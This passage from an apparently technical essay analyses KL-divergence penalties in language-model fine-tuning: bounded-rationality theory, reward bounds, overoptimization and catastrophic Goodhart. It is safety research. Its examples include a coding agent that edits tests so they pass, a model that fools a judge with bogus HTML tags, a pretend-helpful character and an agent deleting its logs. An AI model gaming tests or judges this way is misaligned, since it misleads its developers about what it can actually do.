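At λ = 1, the penalty for one nat of KL divergence equals the whole difference in utility between the best and worst actions, so the agent mostly sticks to its habits, though it gives up less often and tries to fix the bug more often. At λ = 10, it is nearly as likely to edit the test as to fix the bug, and at λ = 100 it only edits the test. The probability of the honest fix rises and then falls as λ increases, so moderate optimization can seem to improve the agent's character.

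As λ approaches zero, the policy returns to the prior. As λ goes to infinity, the agent becomes a perfect utility maximizer. If several actions tie for best, it chooses among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. KL then levels off at ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats, so a cap of 5 nats wouldn't restrict this agent. An action with zero prior probability stays at zero for every finite λ.

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, describe the same limits in economic terms. Agents fall back on their prior beliefs when information is too costly and maximize utility when it is free. The paper illustrates why the prior matters with an old puzzle, in which a traveler who is indifferent between a car and a blue bus is then offered a red bus. A rule based only on utility gives each option a probability of one third, so the car's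 probability falls from one half even though the new bus differs only in color. A suitable prior can keep the car at one half and give each bus one quarter. This problem is extreme for language models because the same plan can be worded in countless ways, and the reference policy determines the total probability of those wordings.

### The value of a decision

*Z*, which physicists call the partition function, is the average of $e^{\lambda U}$ under the prior. Ortega and Braun interpret (1/λ) ln *Z* as a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent would value as much as the chance to make the decision. The certainty equivalent is the average utility under the prior when the agent has no resources, which is 0.43 for the coding agent, and rises to the utility of the best action when resources are unlimited.

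For small λ, the value is roughly the prior's average utility plus λ/2 times the variance of utility under the prior. The coding agent's variance is 0.077, so this approximation gives a value of 0.469 at λ = 1, close to the true 0.465. A little deliberation helps most when outcomes under the prior vary widely in utility. The same approximation leads to the square-root law relating reward to KL.

When a decision has several steps, Gottwald and Braun show that the free energy of the later steps plays the role of utility in the earlier ones. Suppose an agent chooses between a branch that pays 0.6 for certain and a branch where acting on habit yields 1 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise. The average payoff of the risky branch under the agent's habits is 0.01. At λ = 10, its free energy is 0.54, because the agent can steer toward the good outcome after entering the branch. At λ = 100, its free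 energy is 0.95, so the agent prefers it to the certain 0.6.

The same recursion applies to a language model that generates text one token at a time. At the optimum, training multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the value of everything that could follow. A harmless opening sentence can become much more common simply because it leads to a high-scoring continuation that the reference model rarely produces.

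### KL as a number of draws

The idea that an agent optimizes its own deliberation leads to a paradox. Finding the best trade-off between utility and effort is harder than finding the best action, so an agent with limited resources would be even less able to do it. Ortega and Braun resolve this by having the agent search at random until its resources run out. The free energy describes this behavior from the outside, and the agent itself never solves the trade-off problem.

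Ortega and Braun use the example of an urn of numbered balls. The agent draws *m* balls, putting each one back, and keeps the largest number it has seen. More draws give a better result, with diminishing returns. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. Ortega and Braun also prove that the tilted policy and the best-of-*m* distribution converge as λ and *m* grow together. Both distributions end up entirely on the best option in this limit, so the theorem doesn't show that they are similar when the agent draws only a few times.

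Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, have a more convincing version, which uses rejection sampling:

1. Draw an action *x* from the prior.
2. Accept it with probability $e^{\lambda(U(x) - U_{\max})}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible utility.
3. If it fails the test, draw again.

The accepted actions follow the tilted policy, because the test multiplies each prior probability by a number proportional to $e^{\lambda U(x)}$. The expected number of draws is

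$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_{\max}}}{Z} \;\ge\; e^{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_0)}$$

The inequality holds because the log of the left side is λ$U_{\max}$ − ln *Z*, while the KL is λ times the average utility of the tilted policy, minus ln *Z*, and the average utility cannot exceed $U_{\max}$. So the KL is a lower bound on the log of the number of draws. A KL of 10 nats means at least 22,000 draws, and 20 nats means at least 485 million.

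The bound can be loose. At λ = 10, the coding agent needs 44 draws on average, but the lower bound from its 1.53 nats is only 4.6. At λ = 100, where the agent always edits the test, the average and the bound are both 100.

### The mapping onto fine-tuning

The theory applies to fine-tuning when the reference policy is the prior, reward is the utility and β is 1/λ. The free energy is then the usual penalized objective. A hard cap leads to the same family of policies, since Gottwald and Braun show that an agent can either maximize utility under a cap on resource use or trade the two off at a fixed rate chosen to meet that cap.

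Lambert quotes a β of 0.05, which corresponds to λ = 20. At that setting, the coding agent would edit the test about 98% of the time and use 4.4 nats of KL, well below the 20 that such a penalty could allow.

Each prompt has its own prior and tilted policy. Using the same β for every prompt limits only the average KL, so KL can be higher on prompts where there is more reward to gain. Gottwald and Braun note that limiting the KL in each situation separately would require a different λ for each.

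Although the formulas match, Ortega and Braun's agent deliberates afresh for each decision, while fine-tuning does its search during training and stores the result in the model's weights. The trained model then does about as much computation per token as the reference model. So if KL measures deliberation in fine-tuning, it measures the search done during training.

Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* turns the sampling procedure into a training method. When λ is high and the reward is hard to find, rejection sampling could take a very long time. The method therefore accepts samples at a λ close to zero, fine-tunes the model on them, treats the result as the new prior and repeats. Evans and Prokopenko similarly model people's decisions in the Sydney housing market, using past decisions as the next period's prior beliefs. In both cases each step stays close to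 the latest prior, but the total distance from the original prior can still become large, as it does when developers reset the reference model.

### The same formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, instead interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then normalizes. Here the hypotheses are the possible outputs, the prior is the reference policy and the evidence is the assumption that the output is optimal. The likelihood for output $x$ is $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is a valid probability only if the reward isn't positive. Subtracting the maximum reward ensures this without changing the policy.

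At λ = 10, the likelihoods for the coding agent are 0.018 for fixing the bug, 0.000045 for giving up and 1 for editing the test. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities gives about 0.0128, 0.00001 and 0.01, which normalize to the 56%, 0.06% and 44% in the table. These likelihoods are also the acceptance probabilities in rejection sampling.

Gottwald and Braun show that ordinary Bayesian inference is a special case of bounded rationality, in which the utility is the average log-likelihood per data point and λ is the number of data points. On this reading, setting β to 0.05 amounts to treating the reward as 20 independent observations that all agree, which is a lot of confidence to place in one reward model.

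Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL penalty is needed. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even when the reward is perfect. They call this distribution collapse and cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization and other tasks. With the penalty, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the trained policy to the tilted policy, by the identity derived above. This makes KL-penalized training a form of variational inference, the standard method of approximating a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution.

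This reading splits fine-tuning into choosing a target distribution (modelling) and reaching it (inference). Training is only one way to reach a target. To stop a chatbot from cursing, for example, a developer can define the target as the reference distribution restricted to outputs without curses, then sample from the reference and discard any output that contains one. Arguments based on the tilted policy concern only the target, so they don't establish what goals a real training run might install on the way there.

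Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning. They argue that it degenerates without KL minimization, while KL minimization works well on its own. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the KL in the opposite direction. The first claim has not held up well, since GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models went through reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and are usable. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their interpretation offers little help with choosing β and doesn't yet explain the square-root law.

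Commenters on the blog version of the paper raised other objections. One argued that developers should usually want a deterministic policy, because the best action isn't random, and that they can reward variety directly if they want varied outputs. This commenter saw staying close to web text as a useful hack because it keeps the model exploring and keeps the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another pointed out that a model that queries a search engine or takes several steps in an environment looks much more like a policy than like a model of text.

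Defenders replied that nobody has a perfect reward, and that the reference contains a lot of human knowledge, so a Bayesian shouldn't let a flawed reward model overrule it completely. One respondent concluded that the disagreement is philosophical and depends on whether you want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

For agents, the critics seem to have the better case, because an agent shouldn't decide whether to delete a database by sampling from a posterior. Their objection is that the tilted policy is a bad target, but it is still the optimum of the penalized objective.

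### From a cost of deliberation to a cap on agency

Each step of the argument that a KL budget limits agency has problems. The argument is roughly that a policy can pursue an objective only by picking out the actions that serve it, that this takes deliberation, and that deliberation requires KL divergence from the reference policy. On this view, a policy with little KL from its reference can't have acquired much ability to pursue anything new.

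**KL doesn't measure computation time.** Gottwald and Braun compare two ways of finding an item in a list. For 1,000 items, checking them one by one takes about 500 comparisons on average, while repeatedly halving a sorted list takes about 10. Both methods narrow 1,000 candidates to one, so the KL divergence is 6.9 nats either way.

The gap in the number of draws needed for the same KL can be far larger. Suppose a task consists of 30 choices between two options, only one of which is right, and the reference picks at random. Getting all 30 right every time takes a KL of 20.8 nats. An agent that learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was correct needs about a billion draws on average. With feedback after each choice, it needs an average of two draws per choice, or 60 in total. A reward that gives partial credit moves training toward the second case. A policy can also take a long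 time to act with no KL from the reference, if the reference already reasons for hours before it acts. Ortega, Braun and colleagues say that the relation between the costs in their theory and time or memory requirements is not known.

The best reply is a theorem of Gottwald and Braun. For a fixed prior and utility, raising λ increases the resources the tilted policy requires under every cost function in their broad family, not only KL. They also suggest that KL might be the part of the cost that no better search strategy can remove. The 30-choice task fits this, because the agent needs at least 30 yes-or-no answers to identify the sequence, and 30 bits is 20.8 nats.

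Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested how well people solved combinatorial puzzles under different time limits. The free-energy model fitted the data well, and people relied more on learned habits when they had less time. This supports the theory as a description of people under time pressure, but it doesn't give a conversion between nats and seconds for a neural network. The reply justifies treating KL as a lower bound on the information that selection requires, but that bound doesn't limit what a policy can do with the information.

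**The prior may already be a capable agent.** The theory counts only the resources used to move away from the prior, so it leaves out whatever the prior can already do. A chess grandmaster who plays by instinct has a KL of zero and beats a beginner who has deliberated for an hour. The same problem arises in fine-tuning, where the planner needed only 0.69 nats to switch destinations because it could already plan.

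Gottwald and Braun's theory offers a good answer, because it allows the prior to be optimized too. If an agent must use a single prior for many tasks, the best one is the average of its final policies over those tasks. In their simulation of 20 situations, each with one right choice, an agent with this prior reached the same average utility as an agent with a uniform prior while using less KL. The theory therefore predicts that an agent that uses its resources well will have skilled habits, and KL measures what the agent must add to those habits in a given situation.

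That is a fair defense of the theory, but accepting it means accepting the point about fine-tuning, because a language model's reference policy is a very good prior that even adapts to each prompt. If we measured KL from a less informed prior, such as uniformly random tokens, a change of 0.69 nats in the choice of destination would be negligible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model whose text has one nat of entropy per token is about 10.5 nats per token away from that prior, or 21,000 nats over 2,000 tokens, and nearly all of that comes from producing ordinary language.

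**The formula works with any utility function.** Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that, given any policy, one can construct an objective for which it is optimal. Here, if a policy $p$ gives every action a positive probability, setting $U(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$ makes $p$ the tilted policy, so even a model that training has ruined is optimal for some utility function.

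Doubling the inverse temperature λ and halving every utility leaves the policy unchanged, so behavior alone can't show whether an agent has weak preferences and ample resources or strong preferences and few resources. The KL also doesn't depend on what the utility is about, as in the earlier example of the taco button and the perfect-world button.

Ortega and Lee's main result offers a partial answer. They prove that maximizing the free energy is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then subtracts an amount $C(x)$ from the utility of each action $x$, incurring a penalty of $p_0(x)e^{\lambda C(x)}$. Raising $C(x)$ adds little to the penalty when the prior rarely takes action $x$, so the agent has to be most careful about moving toward such actions. At the solution, every action has the same utility after the subtraction.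 For the coding agent at λ = 10, the adversary subtracts 0.4 more from editing the test than from fixing the bug, which is exactly the difference between their scores.

So the agent doesn't need to know that its utility function is right. The KL penalty makes it behave as though someone might have overrated the actions it would switch to without the penalty, and in the coding example someone had overrated them.

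This protects against a reward that overrates some actions, up to a point set by λ, but it doesn't help when two different objectives earn the same reward. At the optimum, the odds between two outputs change only if their rewards differ. If a helpful character and one that only pretends to be helpful would give equally good answers to every training prompt, training to the optimum leaves the odds between them as they were in the reference.

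## How much reward a KL budget can buy

The free energy trades off reward against KL, so the same algebra limits how much reward a policy can gain within a given KL budget. If the reference policy rarely produces extreme rewards, the gain grows at most as the square root of the KL. If extreme rewards are more common, the gain may have no limit.

### The square-root bound

No policy can have a higher free energy than the tilted policy, whose free energy is (1/λ) ln *Z*. Setting λ to 1 and writing $f$ for the utility turns this fact into the entropy inequality:

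$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

It holds for every policy and every function $f$ of the output, so we can choose $f$ to suit the problem. Let $K$ be the KL and μ the average reward under the reference. Taking $f = t(r - \mu)$ for some positive number $t$, and dividing by $t$, gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{t(r-\mu)}\right]$$

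The last term depends on how often the reference produces unusually high scores. If its rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the term is exactly $t\sigma^2/2$. A reward is sub-Gaussian if some σ keeps the term from ever exceeding that value, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. For such a reward, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ whatever $t$ we pick. The best choice is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, and the result is

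$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

With a KL budget of 10 nats, the average reward can rise by at most 4.5σ. Doubling that gain would take 40 nats. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of this limit. The proof assumes nothing about the training method, so a better algorithm can't break the limit, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) points out.

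When the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the limit exactly. It shifts the distribution up by σ²/β without changing its shape, at a KL of σ²/2β². Other policies gain a little less with the same budget. For example, always choosing from the reference's top 1 in 22,026 outputs also takes 10 nats but gains 4.1σ, compared with 4.5σ for the tilted policy. The purchasing assistant with a small, persistent bias also reached the limit. Its 20 nats raised supplier A's recommendations by √(2 × 20) ≈ 6.3 standard deviations.

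When the budget is small, the formula is accurate even if the reward isn't normally distributed. At low λ, the gain is about λ times the variance of the reward and the KL is about λ²/2 times the variance, so the gain is about √(2*K*) standard deviations. With λ = 1, the coding agent gained 0.068 in average utility at a KL of 0.032 nats, and the formula predicts 0.070.

A reward between 0 and 1, such as a pass or fail on a unit test, is always sub-Gaussian with σ no larger than 1/2. The limit on the increase in average reward is then √(*K*/2), which reaches 1 at 2 nats. Beyond 2 nats the bound rules nothing out, because such a reward can't rise by more than 1. A penalty coefficient of 0.05 can allow 20 nats, so the bound is uninformative for much of today's training with verifiable rewards.

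The bound also works in the other direction. Putting a minus sign in front of $f$ shows that the average reward can't fall by more than σ√(2*K*) either. This is probably the more useful half for safety, because it applies to scores that nobody trained on. If human ratings of a model's honesty are sub-Gaussian under the reference, a 2-nat budget keeps the average rating from dropping by more than 2σ, whatever the training reward was. (That is still a big drop.)

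### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is a good test of the bound because its KL has a simple formula. Suppose every response has a different score, and let *u* be the fraction of the reference's responses that score lower than a given response. Under the reference, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL is the average log of this density:

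$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the original model for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77σ above the mean, and the most any method could average at that KL is 1.92σ. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24σ, against a limit of 3.44σ. This simple method gets more than 90% of the possible gain in both cases.

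Mroueh shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. It overstates the KL when responses tie in reward. If the reward is pass or fail and the reference passes half the time, the best of 1,000 responses is a random passing response, so the true KL is 0.69 nats.

### Proxy rewards and the hump

In practice, training optimizes a proxy for the true reward that developers care about. The bound applies to each reward separately, so it doesn't guarantee that they rise together.

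In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how proxy reward diverges from true reward. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ("gold") reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized GPT-3-style policies against the proxies.

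The proxy reward kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to √KL, as the bound would suggest. The true reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The experimenters chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. The formula implies that the true reward rises to a peak, then falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the reward returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

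Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. They noted that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

Gao and colleagues found a result that weakens the case for using a KL penalty as a defense against bad rewards. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher true reward, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made runs settle at a lower KL, which was about as good as stopping them early. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

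Methods that don't use a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods that train directly on preference pairs (DPO, IPO and SLiC), using seven penalty strengths and models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as KL grew, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With loose budgets, models were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and its largest model hardly declined.

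Later experiments are more favorable to the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared runs with a KL penalty, runs without one, and runs with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. The gradient penalty steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward but doesn't keep the policy close to the reference.

| Task and scorer | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
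|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model (3B) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School maths, language-model judge (1.5B) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School maths, answer checker (0.5B) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The first row gives win rates against reference answers, and the others give true accuracy. With the language-model judge, the unpenalized model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and got almost no answers right. The KL penalty prevented this, but it lowered accuracy with the answer checker, which is harder to fool. The runs in the first row all used early stopping, so the KL penalty had an effect there beyond that of early stopping.

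These figures compare finished models rather than models at equal KL, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues. But the method that did best in all three rows had no KL budget, so distance from the reference isn't the only thing that matters.

### The exact gain

The square-root formula is a ceiling, and most rewards aren't normal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly how much reward the tilted policy gains:

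$$\text{gain} = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The paper writes λ for the penalty coefficient β, so its λ is not an inverse temperature. The proof needs only the formula for the tilted policy, which gives each output a log ratio of $r/\beta - \ln Z$. Averaging this log ratio over the tilted policy's outputs gives the first KL, and averaging it over the reference's outputs gives minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels $\ln Z$, so the sum of the two KLs equals the gain divided by β.

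For the coding agent at β = 0.1, the two divergences are 1.53 and 1.92 nats. Their sum times β is 0.345, which is the rise in average utility from 0.43 to 0.775. When rewards are normal, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2*K*).

The formula can't be used directly for prediction because nobody has the tilted policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrote the gain as the covariance, under the reference policy, between the reward and $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Developers can estimate this covariance and the corresponding KL by sampling responses from the reference and scoring them. By repeating the calculation for many values of β, they can estimate the highest possible reward at each KL before any training.

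The experiments covered summarization with Pythia-1B and safe answers to harmful prompts with Zephyr-7B, using 10,000 responses per prompt. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every KL. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it at every KL tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. But best-of-n isn't a practical replacement, because matching the limit at the high end of the KL range took almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

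An estimate of the limit from 10,000 samples can't represent a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The samples also have only a 1% chance of including a response that the reference model gives once in a million tries. If such a response gets a very large reward, the true limit could be much higher than the estimate.

A policy below the limit, such as PPO's, has moved further from the reference than its reward required. Some of its KL came from changes that added little or no reward, and the reward curve doesn't show what those changes were.

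Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derived that errors in the proxy change the odds of an output exponentially, just as rewards do. Overrating an output by 0.1 multiplies its odds against correctly rated ones by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. Averaging many reward models helps if their errors are independent and cancel out, but not if they all share a mistake. Shared mistakes are likely when developers fine-tune all the reward models from the same base model.

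### How much budget the data can support

If a proxy comes from human comparisons, a bigger budget eventually stops helping because the comparisons run out of information. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that includes both. With $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses being relevant to any one prompt,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from the limited number of responses the data cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the top response out of $2pM$ relevant ones, and the best of that many normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that reach the same order of growth, so the limit can't be much higher than necessary.

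With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the second term is 8.7 nats. A larger budget can't raise the true reward further, although it can still raise the score on a badly fitted proxy. Doubling the data would add only 0.69 nats. This model predicts a plateau in true reward, so it doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-n selection and reweighting sampled responses to imitate the tilted policy. A constant plus a term proportional to √(ln *M*) fitted the results with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Formulas based on √*M* had an R² between 0.72 and 0.80, and those based on *M* itself fitted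 even less well.

The evidence for logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain ln *M* fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(ln *M*) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range it is nearly a linear function of ln *M*. The fits use the best result over all values of KL, so they test only how reward depends on *M*, not the √*K* part of the law. No one trained a policy in these experiments.

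### Where the bound fails

The entropy inequality contains the average of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ under the reference. If high rewards are too common, this average is infinite for every positive $t$, and the inequality gives no finite bound on the gain. Such rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Incomes and financial returns are standard examples.

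The maximum gain for four kinds of reward, in standard deviations under the reference, shows how much the tail matters:

| Reward under the reference | Largest gain at 0.01 nats | Largest gain at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 50% pass | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Normal | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | 0.15 | 12.6 |
| Log-normal (heavy-tailed) | no limit | no limit |

The exponential reward isn't sub-Gaussian, but its tail is light enough to keep the limit finite. Mroueh proves that for rewards like this one, the bound has an extra term proportional to *K*. He suggests that a reference model with fatter reward tails would therefore let developers exceed the square-root limit. This is a good idea only if the high-scoring outputs are actually good.

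*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the result in the last row. For any heavy-tailed reward, target average and KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$, raising the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, and slightly scaling down the probabilities of all other rewards. The average rises by about $c$ or more, because a probability of $c/t$ multiplies rewards of at least $t$. The KL is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so raising the threshold drives the KL to zero while the gain stays at about $c$ or more.

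Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-2}$. Under the reference, rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million. A new policy gives them a probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its KL is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-8}} \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105 \text{ nats}$$

These rewards add at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the average, which was 2 under the reference. Raising the threshold to a million, with the same probability of 0.001, adds at least 1,000 and uses 0.020 nats of KL. This increases the gain a hundredfold while less than doubling the KL.

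In 999 responses out of 1,000, this policy does what the reference would do. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian, the square-root bound still applies, so at 0.0105 nats the true reward can't change by more than 0.14σ in either direction, even though the proxy rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that all the optimization was wasted, not that the model did something terrible. But if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, because a few outputs are disastrous, a tiny KL doesn't limit how far it can fall.

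With a heavy-tailed reward, a KL penalty doesn't help at any strength. The normalizing constant *Z* is infinite, so the tilted policy doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Training won't necessarily find such policies, even though they exist. In the worked case, a run of one million episodes has about a 1% chance of producing even one reward above 10,000. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about the theorem, argued that if rewards this extreme did shape the policy, developers could easily spot them as outliers in the training logs. A respondent agreed that detection would be possible, but worried about future training methods that are more opaque or better at optimizing for situations the model never visited. The commenter seems to be right about current methods.

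### Do real rewards have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except that Starling's was ambiguous on random tokens.

Sampling is a bad way to find very rare outputs, so the paper also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm originally designed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in reward, which is far less reward per nat than in the worked case.

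These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also produced gibberish, which a language model is extremely unlikely to generate. A fluent response that the reward model wrongly scores highly would take far less KL, and this search wasn't designed to find one. A model with a limited context has finitely many outputs, so its rewards can't have an infinite tail. But a small KL budget could still allow a large increase in average reward if some outputs have enormous scores without being correspondingly rare.

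Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially to study the problem. But reward can also come from other sources. The blog post lists physics simulators, where exploits can produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and judges that rate on an unlimited scale and could be manipulated into giving a huge score. An agent rewarded for profit would have a heavy-tailed reward even if profit were measured correctly.

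The easiest fix is to bound the reward, and most verifiable rewards are already bounded. But clipping can give a large loss and ruin the same reward, which leaves a trading agent no incentive to prefer the loss. Another fix is to cap how many times more likely the policy can make any output. In the worked case, the policy made rewards above 10,000 about 100,000 times as likely. With a cap of 100, those rewards would add only 0.02 to the average reward.

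Zhang and colleagues propose something in between, a budget measured in Rényi divergence. KL is the average of the log probability ratio, while the order-2 Rényi divergence is the log of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios raise it much more. The policy in the worked case has a KL of 0.0105 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 4.6. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain for many heavy-tailed rewards, though the proof requires tails that eventually fall faster than any power of $t$, which excludes $t^{-2}$ tails. In their training runs, with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

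Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. The true reward falls in Gao's curves, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence.

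In their example of how this can happen, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad responses. For middling responses, within one standard deviation of the mean, the proxy has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all responses with extremely high proxy scores are middling ones with a large positive error, because an error of 10 is much more likely than a true reward of 10. Stronger selection for high proxy scores therefore brings the true reward back to average.

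### One score at a time

The bound applies to one fixed score and uses that score's σ. It can tightly limit the change in training reward and still allow a complete change in something else. For example, the planner's switch to destination B took 0.69 nats. If reaching B scores 1 and reaching A scores 0, the bound allows the average score to rise by 0.59, and the switch raised it by only 0.5. If the training reward was the same at both destinations, the switch didn't change that reward at all.

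A reward gain well within the limit doesn't account for all of the KL. Suppose a policy has a KL of 2 nats from the reference, and its reward, which is normally distributed under the reference, has risen by 1σ. That gain requires only 0.5 nats. The other 1.5 nats are enough to make the policy always do something that the reference did 22% of the time, provided that this behavior doesn't affect the reward. The 0.5 nats that raised the reward could have produced more careful answers, flattery, or a new objective that happens to score well.

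## How probable a KL budget lets a rare behavior become

The reward bound limits an average score, but for safety, people often care more about one particular behavior, such as whether an agent deletes its own logs during an episode. We can ask how far a KL budget lets training raise the probability of that behavior.

### The event bound

Let $p$ be the probability of the behavior under the reference and $q$ its probability after training. Sort all possible outputs into two bins, those that show the behavior and those that don't. Sorting throws information away, so it can only lower the KL. What remains is a KL between two coins, and the budget $K$ has to cover it:

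$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the ceiling. Multiplying the probability of every output in the first bin by $q/p$ and that of every other output by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ always gives a policy that reaches it, so a lower ceiling requires a further assumption about the training.

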